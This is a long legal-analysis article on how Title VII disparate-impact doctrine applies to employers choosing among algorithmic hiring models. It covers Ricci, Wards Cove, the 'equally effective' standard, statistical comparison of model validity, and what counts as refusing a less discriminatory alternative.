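Their arguments about the statute are strong, but their claim that the Supreme Court's decisions raise no constitutional concern is less convincing. The *Ricci* majority resolved the conflict within Title VII and expressly left the constitutional question undecided. In a 2015 housing case, *Inclusive Communities*, the Court warned that disparate-impact liability without adequate safeguards would raise "serious constitutional questions".

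Neither side's view binds a judge. Husch Blackwell told clients that the opinion does not amend Title VII or override Supreme Court precedent, and that private plaintiffs can still sue. The lawyers and labor economists whom Bloomberg Government interviewed said much the same, and warned employers not to treat the opinion as permission to stop monitoring their selection tools. The legal risk arises when an employer acts on a count of how many men and women a model passes, since counting alone does not select anyone.

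### Whether comparing models before use is different

Pauline Kim, a coauthor of *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, thinks lawyers should first ask whether a developer who takes race into account while building a model has discriminated against anybody. Many instead assume that this is discrimination against white applicants, and then ask whether affirmative-action law excuses it. No version of a model is the neutral default, so an applicant who would have passed under one version has no more right to it than another applicant has to a different version.

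The *Ricci* majority gave this argument its best support. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design it to provide "a fair opportunity for all individuals, regardless of their race". The Court also approved of New Haven's efforts to include minority firefighters in designing the exams. It condemned invalidating the results after candidates had relied on the process. An earlier appeals court decision, *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), also supports the argument. The Second Circuit allowed a New York county to design a police exam with the aim of reducing its impact on Black applicants, because the county scored everyone's answers the same way.

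The opposing side can answer that comparing two finished models is not quite what the *Ricci* majority had in mind. New Haven's testing company tried to write fair questions, but it did not write two exams, estimate how many white and Black candidates would pass each, and choose between them on that basis. A developer who runs both models on past employees' records knows roughly what the racial results will be. The developer chooses before launch, as the Court's passage requires, but relies on the kind of statistic that the Court would not let New Haven act on.

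Kim's side still has the stronger argument under existing law. The majority stressed that the firefighters had spent months and a lot of money preparing for a test whose rules the city had announced, whereas nobody has prepared for a model that the employer has not yet chosen. An employer also could hardly design a test to be fair to all groups without checking how each group does on it. But this argument is an inference from a passage that was not necessary to the Court's decision, and some current justices may prefer Scalia's view that choices made in designing a test can also be discriminatory.

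### Using group data to train a model and to test it

A developer can use information about race or sex at different points, with different legal risks. The riskiest choice is to make it an input to the finished model, which may then give a man and a woman with identical records different scores. Almost anyone would consider that disparate treatment, and it probably also violates § 2000e-2(l).

A developer can instead use the data only in training. The training program looks for the most accurate model whose gap in selection rates stays below some limit, and the finished model does not take an applicant's sex as an input. But the program may meet the limit by giving weight to traits that don't help predict job performance. Suppose playing softball does not help predict sales but appears more often on women's résumés. The program might give points for softball only because doing so raises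 the number of women selected. The same formula applies to every applicant, but the points for softball work as a hidden preference for women, and an employer would find them hard to defend as job related.

The more cautious method is to use group data only to test finished models. Each model is then trained only to predict performance, so the softball problem can arise only by accident. Scalia's objection still applies, because the employer chooses a model for its effect on groups. If the law depends on motive, testing 1,000 models and keeping the one with the smallest gap is not very different from training a model to have a small gap.

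King and Wang nevertheless think that a constraint in training can be lawful. They describe a paradox in which an employer must adopt an alternative when a plaintiff proves one, but may fear a reverse-discrimination suit if it adopts the same alternative voluntarily. They propose that the program consider only models that would select women, in the training data, at a rate no lower than women's share of the current workforce, and then pick the most accurate of these. The employer may use the resulting model only if it predicts performance about as well as the existing method.

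Proponents of constraining the model argue that the constraint isn't a quota because it applies to how the developer estimates the model, not to whom the model later selects. If fewer women than expected pass once people apply, the employer does nothing about it. Proponents also distinguish *Ricci* on the grounds that the employer chooses the model before anyone applies, no identifiable person loses a promotion, and a systematic search can supply the strong evidence that New Haven lacked.

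The distinction is real, but it would not satisfy Scalia. When future applicants resemble the people in the training data, a model built to select at least 30% women will usually come close to that figure. An opponent would call this a quota imposed one step earlier. The proposed floor is also based on the makeup of the workforce rather than on who applies, which makes the method look more like racial or sexual balancing than it needs to.

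The floor also doesn't guarantee much for applicants. Suppose women are 30% of the current sales staff, and 100 men and 100 women apply for 50 interviews. A model that selects 15 women and 35 men meets the floor, but the impact ratio is 0.43 (15% divided by 35%). King and Wang accept that the result may still be biased, though less so than the old method. An employer worried about disparate impact would do better to compare the two groups' selection rates directly.

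### One employer, before launch and after

Suppose the employer with the sales job expects 1,000 men and 1,000 women to apply. According to its tests, the first model would pass 500 men and 300 women, an impact ratio of 0.60. The second is equally accurate and would pass 410 men and 390 women, a ratio of 0.95. Both models would advance 800 people. The employer might choose the second model before launch because of its smaller gap. Or it might launch the first, see the same results among real applicants, and then run everyone through the second.

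| Position | Choosing the second model before launch | Rescoring the same applicants after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Scalia's concurrence | Intentional discrimination, though Title VII may require it | Intentional discrimination, though Title VII may require it |
| *Ricci* majority | Probably lawful test design | Unlawful without a strong basis in evidence, and perhaps even with one |
| Kim | Lawful, because nobody has a right to the first model | Much harder to defend, because people lose a result they already had |
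| King and Wang | Lawful if the models predict about equally well | Outside their proposal, which changes no results afterwards |

Before launch, the employer has a good second defense. Even if a court held that the choice was based on sex, the employer could show that the first model's predicted ratio was well below four-fifths and that it had found another model just as accurate. That evidence gives it a strong basis to expect liability if it used the first model, whereas New Haven could show only the gap.

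This defense gets weaker as the gap gets smaller. An employer whose first model had a ratio of 0.97 would have little reason to fear a disparate-impact suit. If it switched models to reach 1.00, and a court adopted Scalia's view of design, it could not defend the switch by showing a strong basis in evidence.

If the employer switched models after launch, at least 90 men who had passed would fail. They would be identifiable, as Ricci and the other firefighters were, although they would not have spent months studying for the first model. The employer would have better evidence about the alternative than New Haven had, and might meet the *Ricci* standard. But it would also have to comply with § 2000e-2(l). When the Court considered banding, it held that adjusting results after seeing them was forbidden, and it did not suggest that stronger evidence would have made a difference. A court could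 treat the second model's scores the same way.

The employer could instead keep the first round's results and use the second model for later vacancies. King and Wang think New Haven might have fared better if it had changed only its future exams, and the Court's passage on test design supports this view. The women whom the first model rejected could still sue under clause (ii), with the second model as their alternative. The employer would reply, as the Court said New Haven could have, that rescoring the first round would have been disparate treatment.

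## How good the alternative must be: what "equally effective" means for a model

The employer in the last example had two models that predicted sales equally well. More often, the model with the smaller gap will also predict slightly worse, and the employer will argue that this disqualifies it as an alternative. Title VII sets no numerical limit on how much worse an alternative can predict. Congress told courts to apply the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, and lawyers still disagree about what that law was.

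### The day before *Wards Cove*

Clara Watson, a Black woman, applied for four supervisory jobs at a Texas bank, and each went to a white person. Her case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), established that plaintiffs can use disparate-impact law against decisions based on a supervisor's judgment, not just against tests. Justice O'Connor worried that employers would quietly adopt quotas because they could not easily defend such judgments in court. She therefore insisted on high standards of proof for plaintiffs. In her view, the "cost or other burdens" of an alternative help determine whether it would be "equally as effective" as the employer's own practice. Only three other justices joined this part of her opinion, so it did not bind lower courts. Justice Blackmun, joined by two others, wrote that her account of each side's burden of proof was "flatly contradicted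 by our cases".

On June 5, 1989, O'Connor's view won a 5–4 majority of the U.S. Supreme Court in *Wards Cove*, a case about salmon canneries. The federal government's brief, *Wards Cove Packing Company, Inc., et al* (1988), had argued for an alternative that "equally serves" the employer's goals. The Court ruled that any alternative "must be equally effective". It repeated O'Connor's sentence about cost and told judges to "proceed with care" before ordering an employer to change how it hires. The case might never have reached the stage where these instructions applied, because the workers had not yet proved a disparate impact.

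Senator Howard Metzenbaum introduced a bill to overturn *Wards Cove* about two weeks later. According to King and Wang, that bill did not mention alternatives. President George H. W. Bush vetoed a later version, which he said would lead to quotas, and alternatives did not appear in any bill until January 1991. Under the compromise that passed that year, a plaintiff's showing about an alternative must follow "the law as it existed on June 4, 1989". The Court decided *Wards Cove* the next day, so Congress clearly meant to undo what the decision said about alternatives, but it did not replace it.

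The Supreme Court had said little about alternatives before June 5. In *Albemarle*, it asked only whether another device "would also serve" the employer's interest in efficient and trustworthy workmanship. Scherer, King and Mrkonich think this set the bar "rather low", so an alternative could be somewhat worse than the employer's test if it was still good enough (*Applying Old Rules to New Tools*). Black and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They argue that Congress rejected the reasoning of *Wards Cove* in 1991, so an alternative has to be comparable but not necessarily equally effective.

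Overturning a decision does not make its opposite the law, however, and the word "equally" was already in use before 1989. O'Connor's opinion in *Watson* predates the cutoff date, so an employer can cite it as part of the earlier law, though it is not binding. Even *Lorillard*, the appeals court decision most helpful to plaintiffs, referred to alternatives that would accomplish the employer's purpose "equally well". The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights used the same words in 1990, when it summarized disparate-impact law before turning to the Court's recent changes. The Uniform Guidelines had used "substantially equally valid" since 1978. The law of June 4 probably required an alternative to be nearly as effective as the employer's practice, but not to match it exactly.

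### The formulas courts use now

Courts have not settled on one wording since 1991. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court applied the third step to New Haven's exams and asked for an "equally valid" alternative. *Ricci* is probably the best recent authority for a strict standard, but the Court did not explain how close two tests must be to count as equally valid.

In *Adams v. City of Chicago* (2006), a police promotions case, the Seventh Circuit required the alternative to have "substantially equal validity". Another passage of the opinion, quoted on the blog Jottings By An Employer's Lawyer (2006), uses a stricter phrase, requiring the alternative to be "equally valid and less discriminatory". King and Wang describe "substantially equal validity" as the rule that lower courts followed before *Watson*, but the cases they cite for it date from 2003 and 2006.

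The Eleventh Circuit used a softer phrase in *Fitzpatrick v. City of Atlanta* (1993), where it said a plaintiff could win with an alternative that was "comparably as effective" for the employer's needs. The EEOC's "comparably effective" in Question 7 is nearly the same. The formulas may also differ less than they seem to. In *Cureton v. NCAA* (1999), a case about college athletes under another civil rights law, a trial judge read "equally effective" as "equivalent, comparable, or commensurate rather than identical". (An appeals court later reversed the decision.)

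Plaintiffs can meet even the stricter wording. In *Brown v. City of Chicago* (1998), a trial judge found the city's police promotion exam valid, but also found that the city could have used an equally valid and less discriminatory method, which combined promotion by exam rank with promotion on merit. The Seventh Circuit recounted this finding in *Bryant v. City of Chicago* (2000). Like *Bridgeport Guardians*, *Brown* is a reason to doubt King and Wang's count.

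The formulas also differ on cost. Under the wording of *Watson* and *Wards Cove*, cost is part of effectiveness, so an expensive alternative may fail even if it predicts performance well. "Equally valid" and "substantially equal validity" compare only how well two procedures measure or predict performance. An employer that wants a court to consider cost under those formulas has to argue that saving money is one of its legitimate needs, as Los Angeles County successfully did in *Clady*. "Comparably effective" doesn't settle whether cost counts. In *MacPherson v. University of Montevallo* (1991), decided under *Wards Cove*, the Eleventh Circuit required the plaintiff to show at least that the alternative was economically feasible.

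In 2013, the Department of Housing and Urban Development rejected the "equally effective" standard for housing. It reasoned that the standard suited housing less well than employment because many housing practices are hard to quantify. An employer could argue that the standard therefore suits hiring models, whose performance developers can measure precisely.

### From a phrase to a margin

For two models, the legal standard comes down to a pair of conditions:

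Performance of the alternative ≥ performance of the current model − margin

Impact ratio of the alternative > impact ratio of the current model

Black and colleagues define equal performance this way in their shorter article, with a margin that depends on the context. If "equally effective" means identical, the margin is zero. The other formulas allow some loss, but no court has set a numerical limit for any of them.

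No statute or agency sets the margin either. In a lawsuit, each side's expert would propose one, and the judge or jury would decide. Three civil rights lawyers, including John Relman, whose firm later monitored Upstart, predicted in a 2014 article on housing that the acceptable loss of predictive power would "likely turn on a case-by-case inquiry". An employer choosing a model therefore has to guess the margin, and its own past choices may be the best guide. If a company retrains its model every few months and accepts changes of 0.01 in validity each time, it can hardly call a loss of 0.005 unacceptable when the purpose is to reduce a gap between groups.

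How performance is measured matters as much as how large a gap in performance is allowed. Two models may predict average sales equally well, while one is better at finding the very best salespeople or avoiding those who will quit. An employer could keep adding requirements until only its preferred model passed. Black and colleagues warn that each new requirement reduces the number of models that perform about equally well. They would therefore make the employer justify its definition of performance as part of its defense, rather than have courts defer to that definition.

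*Albemarle* gives some support for this kind of scrutiny. The paper mill had tried to validate its tests against supervisors' ratings, but the Court found the ratings "extremely vague and fatally open to divergent interpretations", so nobody could tell what the supervisors had been rating. A developer that trains a model on similar ratings has the same problem, and a small difference in how well two models predict those ratings is very weak evidence that one is better at predicting job performance.

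### Three models and 200 jobs

Suppose 600 people from group A and 400 from group B apply for 200 jobs. The developer has three models and has measured the validity of each on the same 400 past employees.

| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio | Validity | Expected performance of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 150 (25%) | 50 (12.5%) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Model 2 | 132 (22%) | 68 (17%) | 0.77 | 0.295 | 0.41 |
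| Model 3 | 126 (21%) | 74 (18.5%) | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

The last column shows how far above the average applicant the people selected should perform, in standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, the top 20% of applicants score an average of 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying 1.4 by the validity gives their expected job performance.

The employer uses Model 1. Switching to Model 2 would bring in 18 more people from group B with almost no loss of validity. The impact ratio would still be slightly below four-fifths, but an alternative only has to reduce the disparate impact, not eliminate it. Switching to Model 3 would bring in 24 more, only six more than Model 2, but would reduce validity by six times as much. A plaintiff who could choose between them should rely on Model 2.

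Each side could present these losses in the way that favors it. Suppose one standard deviation of performance is worth $50,000 a year in profit. Hiring 200 applicants with Model 1 would then earn the employer about $4.2 million a year more than hiring 200 at random. Model 2 would reduce that gain by about $70,000 and Model 3 by about $420,000. The employer would quote the dollar figures, as the power company did in *Mississippi Power & Light*. The plaintiff would reply that Model 2 keeps 98% of the gain and Model 3 keeps 90%.

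### Whether the difference in validity is real

A validity measured on 400 people is an estimate with a standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true value) of about 0.05. Model 1's true validity could easily be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.40, a range that includes the estimates for all three models. The developer might therefore seem to have no evidence that any model is better than the others.

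That would be too pessimistic, because the developer tested all three models on the same people. Suppose the 400 happen to include several excellent salespeople with unimpressive résumés. All three models will score them too low, so all three validities will be too low by about the same amount. This shared error mostly cancels when the developer subtracts one validity from another.

How much cancels depends on how similar the models' scores are. If the scores of two models have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of the difference in validity is about 0.015. It would have been between 0.06 and 0.07 if the developer had tested each model on a separate group of 400. Model 1's lead of 0.005 over Model 2 is a third of one standard error, so the data barely favor either model. Its lead of 0.03 over Model 3 is two standard errors, which is fairly good evidence of a real difference. (If the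 developer picked Model 1 because it had the highest validity on these same 400 people, some of its lead is probably luck.)

A court could treat two models as equally effective when the data can't reliably distinguish their performance. Upstart's monitor did much the same, as have courts that accepted the banding of test scores. Scherer and colleagues say banding is the only change to a selection procedure that has been widely recognized as an adequate alternative.

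But this method makes the margin depend on how much data the employer has. With 40,000 past employees instead of 400, the standard error of the difference would fall to about 0.0015, and a lead of 0.005 would be statistically significant even though its practical value had not changed. An employer with only 50 records could hardly tell a good model from a mediocre one, so nearly any alternative would count as equally effective. A sensible court would ask whether the difference is real and whether it is large enough to matter to the business.

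### Applying the formulas to Models 2 and 3

The results below leave cost aside.

| Standard | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|
| "Equally effective", if it means no loss at all | Fails | Fails |
| "Equally valid", if it means no measurable loss | Qualifies | Borderline |
| "Substantially equal validity" | Qualifies | Probably fails |
| "Comparably effective" | Qualifies | Could go either way |
| "Would also serve" the employer's interest (*Albemarle*) | Qualifies | Probably qualifies |

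Model 2 fails only if the plaintiff must show no loss of validity at all. That requirement would make the third step almost useless for algorithms, because two models rarely have exactly the same measured validity and an employer could always defend the one with the highest score. The closest regulatory example also supports Model 2. In a 2021 bulletin on mortgage lending, the Federal Housing Finance Agency described a lender whose model included a factor that significantly lowered acceptance rates for Black borrowers and only marginally improved predictions of risk. The agency said continuing to use the factor "would be a violation", since the model without it was a less discriminatory alternative.

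The main obstacle to showing that Model 2 is equally effective is the Justice Department's 2026 opinion, because it defers to employers on anything "reasonably debatable". An employer can nearly always find an expert to argue that a 0.005 difference in validity matters. A judge who followed the opinion might accept Model 2 only if its validity were at least as high as Model 1's.

Model 3 is a harder case because its loss is probably real. It gives up a tenth of the benefit of using a model at all, which is more than most people would accept as "substantially equal". Under the looser formulas, a plaintiff could argue that the people Model 3 selects would still perform well above the average applicant, so it does what the employer needs. The employer could fairly answer that it could get three-quarters of the improvement for group B from Model 2 while losing very little.

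### What else counts as a cost

The $70,000 that the employer would lose with Model 2 is the lower validity expressed in dollars, so the employer should not get to count that loss both as reduced effectiveness and as a cost. Other costs are separate, and courts have disagreed about how much of them an employer must bear.

In *Lorillard*, the Fourth Circuit said that avoiding the expense of changing employment practices is not a business purpose that can justify an otherwise unlawful practice. The Third Circuit took a similar view in *Newark Branch, NAACP v. Town of Harrison* (1991), where a town argued that dropping its residence requirement would mean processing more job applications. In a 1971 decision, the EEOC proposed a sliding scale under which an employer should bear more expense when the disparate impact is larger. This approach is sensible but hard to reconcile with *Clady*, where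 the county won on cost-efficiency.

Retraining and revalidation are weak objections to Model 2, because the developer has already built it and measured both models' validity in the same study. They would be stronger if a plaintiff's expert built a new model during the lawsuit, or if the employer had already been using Model 1 for years. The employer would then need a new study, as the city did in *Erdman*.

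Explainability could matter more. Suppose Model 1 adds up points for five facts on a résumé, while Model 2 is a neural network. Scherer and colleagues point out that even the developer may be unable to trace how such a network reached a score. A recruiter could not explain Model 2's score to a rejected applicant, and the employer might find it harder to show a logical connection between the model and the job. A court could reasonably count these difficulties among the "other burdens" that O'Connor mentioned in *Watson*. An employer whose current model is just as opaque could not make this argument.

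Vendor fees are the easiest cost to prove. If the vendor charged $40,000 a year more for Model 2, the employer would pay about $2,200 for each of the 18 additional people it would hire from group B. A judge who followed *Lorillard* might find that reasonable, while one who followed *Clady* might not. A lower fee can help the plaintiff. If Model 2 were $70,000 a year cheaper than Model 1, the saving would offset the lost performance, and Model 2 would be "equally as effective" even by O'Connor's standard.

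## What counts as refusing an alternative, and what development records can prove

A plaintiff could still lose after proving that Model 2 has a smaller gap than Model 1 and almost the same validity, because clause (ii) applies only if the employer "refuses to adopt" the alternative. Burris points out that courts have not firmly established what "refuses" means. The EEOC's sentence about rejected algorithms depends on that meaning, because the agency treats passing over a model during development as a possible refusal.

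### Three readings of "refuses"

On the narrowest reading, the employer must have known about the alternative and declined it before making the challenged decision. Burris favors something close to this, arguing that the plain meaning of "refuse" requires the employer to have been at least somewhat aware of the alternative.

Under a broader reading, the alternative only has to have been available, so that the employer could have found it. This reading fits disparate-impact law, which does not require proof of intent, and the Uniform Guidelines, under which employers are to look for alternatives. In *Howe v. City of Akron*, the court cited *Bryant v. City of Chicago* and wrote that plaintiffs "are not required to have proposed the alternative", only to show that it was available. That helps plaintiffs, but it doesn't settle whether the employer must have known of the alternative, since an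 employer can learn of one from somebody else.

Clause (ii) can also be read as describing what happens in court. The verb "refuses" is in the present tense and follows the plaintiff's "demonstration", which in Title VII means carrying the burden of proof. The plaintiff proves the alternative, and the employer then adopts it or refuses. On this reading, an employer that adopted the alternative at the end of the trial would owe nothing to the applicants it had already rejected, even if it had known about the better model for years.

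### Chicago's police promotions

Two cases about promotions to police sergeant in Chicago are the main authority on when an employer has had a chance to refuse an alternative. The city's 1994 exam had a disparate impact. On January 16, 1997, a task force appointed by the mayor recommended basing 30% of promotions on merit, meaning supervisors' judgments of how well officers did their jobs. On February 22, the city made another round of promotions from the exam list alone. It then hired an expert to develop criteria for merit promotions, and first used them for sergeants in August 1998.

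In *Allen v. City of Chicago* (7th Cir. 2003), Black and Hispanic officers who were not promoted to sergeant in 1998 sued for more merit promotions. Black and Hispanic officers had received 32 of the 73 merit promotions (44%) but only 36 of the 178 that depended on a written exercise (20%). The plaintiffs proposed raising the merit share to 35%, 40% or 50%, and on appeal to 70%. The court said that plaintiffs must "demonstrate a viable alternative and give the employer an opportunity to adopt it", which a vague or shifting proposal ordinarily fails to do. It excused the plaintiffs on this point because Chicago had rejected any increase at all. They still lost because they had no evidence that a much larger merit program would pick equally qualified sergeants.

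In *Adams v. City of Chicago* (2006), officers passed over for promotion in February 1997 argued that the city should have followed the task force's advice, which it had received a month earlier. They also lost, in the Seventh Circuit. Chicago knew about the recommendation, but nobody had yet worked out how to judge which officers would make good supervisors, so the majority held that the city had no available method to refuse. Judge Williams dissented. The city had once taken eight days to go from recommendation to implementation for promotions to lieutenant, and she thought that deferring to an employer's own timetable "invites abuse by defendants acting in bad faith". The majority agreed that an alternative can be available even if the employer hasn't finished studying it, but saw no evidence that Chicago could have built a valid process in a month.

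The Seventh Circuit also ruled that the trial judge should have admitted evidence of Chicago's later merit promotions, because adopting a method later can help show that it was available earlier. If an employer switches to a fairer model in June, applicants it rejected in January can therefore use the switch as some evidence that the model was available then.

In *Brown v. City of Chicago*, the lieutenants' case that plaintiffs won, the alternative was ready to use. After seeing the exam results, the city had selected 13 sergeants for promotion on merit. A non-minority candidate sued under the municipal code, and a state court blocked the promotions. Chicago conceded that merit selection was equally valid and less discriminatory, but argued that the injunction had made it unavailable. The trial judge disagreed because Title VII overrides state law that requires discrimination, and the city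 could have asked the federal court for a ruling to that effect.

Chicago had wanted to use the alternative and had defended it in court, so a refusal evidently doesn't require a bad motive. The remedy is also informative. As *Bryant v. City of Chicago* recounts, the judge ordered the city to promote the 13, with some exceptions, and to give them back pay from April 1995, three years before the ruling. That makes no sense if an employer refuses an alternative only after losing in court. (*Adams* is harder to reconcile with *Brown*, since the majority there cited the same injunction as a sign that Chicago had not refused.)

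### Boston's hair test

In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2016), the First Circuit looked more closely at what counts as refusing an alternative. From 1999 to 2006, the Boston Police Department tested the hair of thousands of officers, cadets and job applicants for drugs. More than 99% of white people and more than 98% of Black people tested negative. Ten Black people, most of them police officers, sued after testing positive for cocaine. Nine of them had lost a job or a job offer. Their experts said the test could not always distinguish drug use from contact with cocaine in the environment, and that Black hair was more likely to absorb and retain the contamination, especially after certain cosmetic treatments.

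The court held that the test was job related because nobody disputed the negative results, which were the great majority. The plaintiffs' alternative was to keep the hair test but follow any positive result with a series of random urine tests, and discipline only people who failed one of them. The court thought a jury could find that this would serve the department equally well. The department already relied on urine tests to monitor officers who returned to work after a positive hair test.

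The plaintiffs could show that the alternative had a smaller impact without a new statistical study. If the hair test had wrongly flagged some Black officers and urine tests would have cleared them, the alternative would necessarily have reduced the racial gap. A rejected applicant could rarely make this argument about a hiring model, because a different model usually changes the results for every group.

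The First Circuit listed several possible readings of "refuses" without choosing one. It asked whether somebody had to propose the alternative specifically, "like a dinner special at a restaurant", or whether it was enough that the alternative was a known option. It was also troubled by requiring that the employer know the alternative would meet its needs with less disparate impact. It reasoned that a plaintiff who proved this would in effect have proved intentional discrimination.

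Knowingly keeping a more discriminatory model does not seem to be enough to prove intentional discrimination. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means acting because of a harmful effect, not merely in spite of it. An employer that knows about a better model but keeps the old one out of inertia has not acted because of the harm. Chicago had not done so in *Brown* either, and the plaintiffs there did not even allege intentional discrimination.

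Neither side in *Jones* had discussed these readings, so the court followed *Allen* and *Adams* "by default (rather than by decision)". The plaintiffs' evidence of refusal was an affidavit dated June 3, 2003, in which their expert, Dr. Kidwell, suggested following the hair test with urine tests. The court held that a jury could find that the department refused this alternative by continuing as before. Only plaintiffs disciplined after the department received the affidavit could win. This cutoff partly reflects how the plaintiffs' lawyers argued the case. They did not claim that the alternative was available earlier, although the department was already using both kinds of test.

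The trial took six days in 2018. A former police commissioner testified to having known early on that the test was affecting Black officers more, according to *Righting a Wrong* (2024), a podcast from WilmerHale, which represented the plaintiffs. The parties then went to mediation, according to Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Victory! Multi-Million Dollar Settlement for Black Police Officers*. The Associated Press reported in November 2023 that Boston had paid $2.6 million to settle with three officers and a cadet. The city had already dropped the test, in either 2020 or 2021; the plaintiffs' lawyers give different years. The judge apparently never ruled on whether Boston had refused the alternative.

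### Which of 200 models did the employer consider?

Suppose a team trains 200 models for the sales job, and its software logs each model's validity and its pass rates for men and women. The most valid model has a validity of 0.30 and an impact ratio of 0.62. Another 44 have a validity within 0.01 of that, and 12 of these have impact ratios above 0.80. A data scientist sorts the log by validity and emails the top five, with their pass rates, to the head of sales, who picks the first. One of the other four has an impact ratio of 0.85.

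The employer considered all five models in the email. If choosing one algorithm over another can ever count as refusing an alternative, it does here, because the head of sales chose the model with the larger gap despite having figures showing that a nearly equal model had a much smaller one.

The log contains 11 more models that were nearly as accurate and had smaller gaps, and nobody looked at them. The plaintiff could argue that the employer considered and rejected these models, just as an employer that ranks 200 applicants by test score and interviews the top five has considered and rejected the other 195. The employer would answer that it dropped the models because they were slightly less accurate, and that nobody thought of them as fairer alternatives. If "refuses" requires knowledge, the employer probably has the better argument, although a judge might think that a company is aware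 "to some extent" of figures in its own files. If it is enough that the employer could have found the alternative, the plaintiff wins easily, because the team only had to sort the log by a different column.

If the software had logged only validity, the plaintiff's expert could still run the saved models and measure their gaps. That would show that a better model existed, but not that the employer knew it.

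The plaintiff should also name a particular model, because a court following *Allen* might find "one of those 12" too vague. The employer could cite *Adams* and argue that the model was just a file on a server, not a finished selection procedure. This argument is weaker than Chicago's, because the city took about 19 months to create its merit process, whereas the team had built and tested all 200 models in the same way. If the employer did a full validity study of only the model it chose, it could fairly ask for time to study the alternative, but not for unlimited time.

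### Alternatives found late, or known only to the vendor

Suppose instead that the employer launches its model in January, finds a better one in June and does nothing. Under the approach in *Jones*, only applicants rejected after the employer found the better model could win at the third step, and perhaps only those rejected after it had a reasonable time to switch.

An outsider can also put an employer on notice of an alternative, since Dr. Kidwell was the plaintiffs' own expert. If an advocacy group showed an employer that removing one feature would halve the gap without reducing accuracy, the employer could no longer claim that it did not know of the alternative. A letter that only urged the employer to use a fairer algorithm would probably not be enough.

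If only the vendor knew about a better model, a plaintiff who has to prove knowledge would need to show that the vendor was the employer's agent. Agency law generally treats an employer as knowing what its agent knows about the work the agent does for it. This rule would help the plaintiff most if the vendor built a custom model or screened applicants on the employer's behalf, and least if it sold the same product to hundreds of companies. The employer could also argue that a version the vendor never offered was not available to it. That argument fails if the vendor offers several versions or lets customers change the settings.

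The table applies the first two readings to these situations.

| What happened | If the employer must have known | If it is enough that the employer could have found it |
|---|---|---|
| A manager saw both models' pass rates and chose the larger gap | Refusal | Refusal |
| The software logged pass rates, but nobody compared them | Arguable | Refusal |
| Nobody measured pass rates | Probably no refusal | Refusal if measuring them was feasible |
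| The employer found a better model after launch | Refusal from then on | Perhaps refusal from launch |
| Only the vendor knew | Refusal only if the vendor's knowledge counts as the employer's | Refusal if the vendor would have supplied it |

If refusal counts only when an employer keeps its model after the plaintiff has proved the alternative in court, none of these differences matters. In every row, the employer would be liable unless it then switched to the alternative.

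### What the records can prove

A development log can supply the figures that the plaintiffs in *Gillespie* lacked and show when the team had them. Timing can matter, since a single date in *Jones* determined which plaintiffs could win. Emails and meeting notes can show who knew about the alternative and why they rejected it. An audit report often proves less, because it may show only that the employer knew about a gap. In *Jones*, Boston's former commissioner knew about the impact of the hair test early on, but the First Circuit dated the possible refusal from the affidavit that proposed an alternative.

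Good records can also protect an employer. An employer that rejected a model because its validity fell sharply on more recent data is much more convincing if it recorded that reason at the time than if it first gives it in court.

Rejected applicants may struggle to get this far. Hilligoss, writing as a Harvard law student on the blog OnLabor, points out that people screened out before an interview have no contact with the employer on which to base a claim, and that vendors may then say their software is a trade secret. In a federal lawsuit, however, trade secrecy usually does not stop a plaintiff from getting the material. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allow a judge to restrict confidential material to the lawyers and their experts, and allow a plaintiff to subpoena a vendor that is not a party to the case. They also require demands to be proportionate, so a request for the log and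 a few named models is more likely to succeed than a request for everything the vendor has.

Hilligoss also describes *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, in which a court held that using a vendor's secret scores to make decisions about teachers violated due process because the teachers could not check the scores. This protection covers public employees with a legal interest in keeping their jobs, but applicants have no such interest.

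Some employers have a lawyer commission their bias tests, hoping attorney-client privilege will keep the results out of court. The privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, so routine product testing does not become privileged just because a lawyer was copied on the email. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege does not cover the underlying facts. The lawyer's report on the 200 models may be protected, but the models and the applicants' records are not, and the plaintiff's expert can use them to redo the count. The head of sales might also have to say under oath whether she knew that another model had a smaller gap.

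The employer also can't rely on tests it keeps secret. To get the credit that Los Angeles County got in *Clady* for its extensive search, the employer would have to disclose its own search and the results, which would normally waive the privilege for related documents too.

Deleting the log is risky. An EEOC regulation, 29 C.F.R. § 1602.14, requires private employers to keep personnel and hiring records for at least a year and, once somebody files a charge, to keep all relevant records until the case ends. A log of unused models may not count as a hiring record. But an employer that should expect a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence, and if it destroys evidence to keep it from the plaintiff, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavorable to the employer. The Uniform Guidelines also list the alternatives investigated, the evidence of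 their impact and the employer's conclusions among the essential contents of a criterion-related validity report, so an employer that follows the Guidelines closely will record much of the evidence a plaintiff needs.

### Whether the EEOC's theory rewards employers that do not test

If a refusal requires knowledge, an employer is better protected if it never counts its selections by sex. Suppose Employer X and Employer Y use the same valid model, with an impact ratio of 0.60. Employer X tested the model's impact by sex and turned down an equally accurate model with a ratio of 0.95. Employer Y never tested for impact. Women rejected by Employer X can use the company's own files as evidence and can claim for the whole period since launch. Women rejected by Employer Y would have to pay an expert to build an alternative, and under *Jones* the company might not have refused anything until it received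 the expert's proposal.

Employer Y's advantage is limited to the third step, though. The women can still prove a disparate impact by counting its selections, and the company must then justify its model. Its ignorance also ends once somebody sends it a specific proposal. And a court might treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as the Supreme Court did in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. The argument for doing so would be strong against an employer that switched off its software's report on pass rates after one worrying result.

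Employer X is in legal trouble only because it found a better model and ignored it. It could have adopted that model before launch and probably avoided the disparate-impact suit. If it had found no good alternative, its development records would have helped its defense.

The incentive not to test is stronger when the alternative is only fairly good, like Model 3, which has a much smaller gap but lower validity. The employer may have sensible reasons to decline such a model, but a plaintiff could then use the employer's log to build a case that either side could win. If the employer adopts the model, the people it screens out might sue. A cautious lawyer could well advise the employer not to test alternatives.

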